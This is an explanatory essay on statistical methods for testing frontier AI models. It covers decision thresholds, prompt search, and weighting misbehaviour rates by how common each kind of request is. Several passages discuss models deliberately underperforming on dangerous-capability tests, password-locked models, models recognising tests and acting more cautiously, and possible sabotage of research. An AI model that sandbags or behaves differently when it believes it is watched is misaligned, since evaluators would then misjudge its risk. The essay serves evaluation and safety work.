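All three summaries assume that the model's measured successes reflect its ability. Suppose the hypothetical model deliberately fails on some items, which lowers its success rate by 15 points under every prompt. Its true mean would be 55%, but testers would still measure 40%. The measured scores for the best prompt and for the result of the actor's search would also be 15 points too low, and the standard errors would not reflect this bias.

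Underperformance on a test matters for misuse if the missing ability would reappear when an attacker uses the model. A model that underperforms for everyone is no more useful to an attacker than it appears. The ability could reappear if the model can distinguish the test from real use and underperforms only on the test, or if an attacker can undo the underperformance with further training.

Redwood Research discusses training a model on some dangerous tasks and then testing it on others. If underperforming lowers the model's reward during training, the training should remove the underperformance. But this works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks. If ten tasks are split into two groups of five, the model might underperform on a single important task in the test group, and training would not correct it. The training also needs people or software that can recognize better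 performance, which becomes difficult once a model exceeds human skill.

Testers can check their elicitation methods on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If a method recovers the hidden ability without the password, that is some evidence that it would also work on a model that had learned to underperform on its own. The evidence is indirect because deliberately trained underperformance may differ from the kind that arises naturally.

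When Redwood Research published its analysis, it thought that models could not yet underperform only on selected dangerous tasks. That judgement predates current models, so a developer can no longer assume it still holds, and should add the results of such training to its estimate before applying any threshold rule.

### A decision rule

METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous abilities describes a developer that needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer either reruns all the tasks, correcting for repeated looks at the data, or treats the model as above the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an imprecise test counts against release. However, rerunning the same tasks with the same prompt doesn't show whether another team would have found a better prompt.

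In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon researchers Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) use a rule that requires evidence of danger. They compare plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model, and specify in advance the participants' background, the imagined actor's budget and the scoring. They count the model's help as material if, on at least one measure, the improvement is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. This must hold both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

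The minimum size prevents a tiny effect from triggering restrictions just because the study was large. But if the true improvement on a measure were exactly 10% of the scale, each comparison would show less than 10% about half the time by chance. A small study would also be less likely to find a significant difference, so a developer could pass a dangerous model by collecting too little data.

For the hypothetical evaluation, a rule that combines METR's burden of proof with reachable elicitation has five steps:

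1. The developer names the actor and the budget. Here, the actor has basic technical training, writes ten prompts and has 20 practice questions.
2. Several testers each imitate the whole search and choose a prompt on the practice questions.
3. They score every chosen prompt on new items and average the results.
4. The developer calculates an upper confidence limit, at a level that reflects the costs of the two errors.
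5. It adds a margin for later gains, and restricts the model if the total reaches 50%.

The costs enter the fourth step as follows. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, M the cost of releasing a model that is above it, and F the cost of restricting one that is below. Releasing has an expected cost of pM, and restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The developer should therefore restrict the model if

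p > F/(F + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model whenever p exceeds 5%. This corresponds to using a one-sided 95% upper limit, if the testers knew little about the model beforehand. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer can use the estimate without adding a margin for uncertainty.

Suppose 20 testers each run the search and score their chosen prompt on their own 100 new items. The searches take 4,000 calls and the scoring takes 2,000. The average score would be about 46%, with a standard error of 1.65 points and a 95% upper limit of about 49%. The standard error includes the differences between the testers' chosen prompts, because each tester ran a separate search.

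The margin can come from a measured trend. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Suppose a doubling adds 1.5 points in the hypothetical evaluation, and the price of tokens will fall to a quarter of its current level before the next test. The actor's budget will then buy two doublings, which add 3 points. The total is 52%, so the developer restricts the model.

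The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 52% | Restrict |
| The actor uses an ordinary prompt without searching | 46% | Release |
| The actor tries 100 prompts | 56% | Restrict |
| No gains before the next test | 49% | Release |
| Later gains of 8 points | 57% | Restrict |
| Both errors cost the same | 49% | Release |
| Only one tester runs the search, then scores the prompt on 2,000 items | 58% | Restrict |

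The row for one tester uses the true variation between searches, which that tester could not have estimated alone.

Three assumptions reverse the decision: that the actor searches, that the model will improve, and that a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. More testing could reverse it too. Running about 170 searches instead of 20 would lower the confidence limit enough to bring the total just under 50%, but it would take more than eight times as many calls. The developer would have to decide whether releasing the model a few months earlier is worth that expense.

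The actor's search adds the most to the mean, at 6 points, while uncertainty and later gains add about 3 points each. If staff disagree about the decision, they should therefore first discuss how many prompts the actor would try and how well the actor could compare them. If the actor can easily check every answer, the calculation should instead count an item as solved when any attempt within the actor's resources succeeds.

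The developer has to set all these assumptions before seeing the scores. Otherwise it could get any decision in the table by adjusting one of them. It also has to state what it will do if the assumptions turn out to be wrong, for instance retesting early if prices fall faster than expected.

### Propensity

For a propensity, testers want to know how often the model will misbehave in use, so they should weight prompts by how common they are. Suppose a company expects three kinds of request:

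| Kind of request | Share of expected use | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.1% |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 2% |
| Pressure to break a rule | 1% | 20% |

The weighted rate is 0.47%, or about 4,700 cases in a million requests. A test with equal numbers of each kind of request would give an unweighted average of 7.4%, almost 16 times too high. Testers should still oversample the rarest kind, because it produces more than 40% of the cases, and then apply the weights when they calculate the average. If users later put pressure on the model twice as often, the company can update the weights without testing again.

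The weights have to cover scaffolds and company instructions as well as users' wording. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself does not establish how a complete system will behave. It proposes keeping the model fixed, varying the software around it, and using a plain chatbot for comparison.

Weighting also fails if the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied this in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, using 55 harmful requests that often led it to mention being tested. The model refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test, and 80% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. Among responses that mentioned a test, it complied 57% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities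 and 25% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety.

The researchers chose the 55 requests because they produced such remarks, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. But the percentages do show that a safety test can make a model look more cautious than it would be with real users. Removing all mention of testing may not fix the result, since the two beliefs are associated with very different behaviour.

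The UK AI Security Institute tried to reduce the problem by making its tests resemble real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it asked models to tell its simulated sessions from real deployment data. On ordinary tasks, most did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage research, models still often said afterwards that they had been in a test, so severe failures are the hardest to test realistically.

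Severe failures also need a separate estimate because they are too rare to affect the weighted mean. If 3,000 representative requests produce no severe failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/3,000, or 1,000 failures per million requests. To lower the limit to one per million, testers would need about 3 million requests without a failure. In practice, they have to use importance sampling or extrapolate from the worst prompts they have found, and such forecasts have large errors.

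A propensity threshold should therefore limit both the weighted rate of ordinary misbehaviour and the chance of any severe failure over the expected number of uses. A model that is often mildly rude could exceed only the first limit, while one that otherwise behaves well but deletes a customer's records once in 100,000 tasks could exceed only the second.
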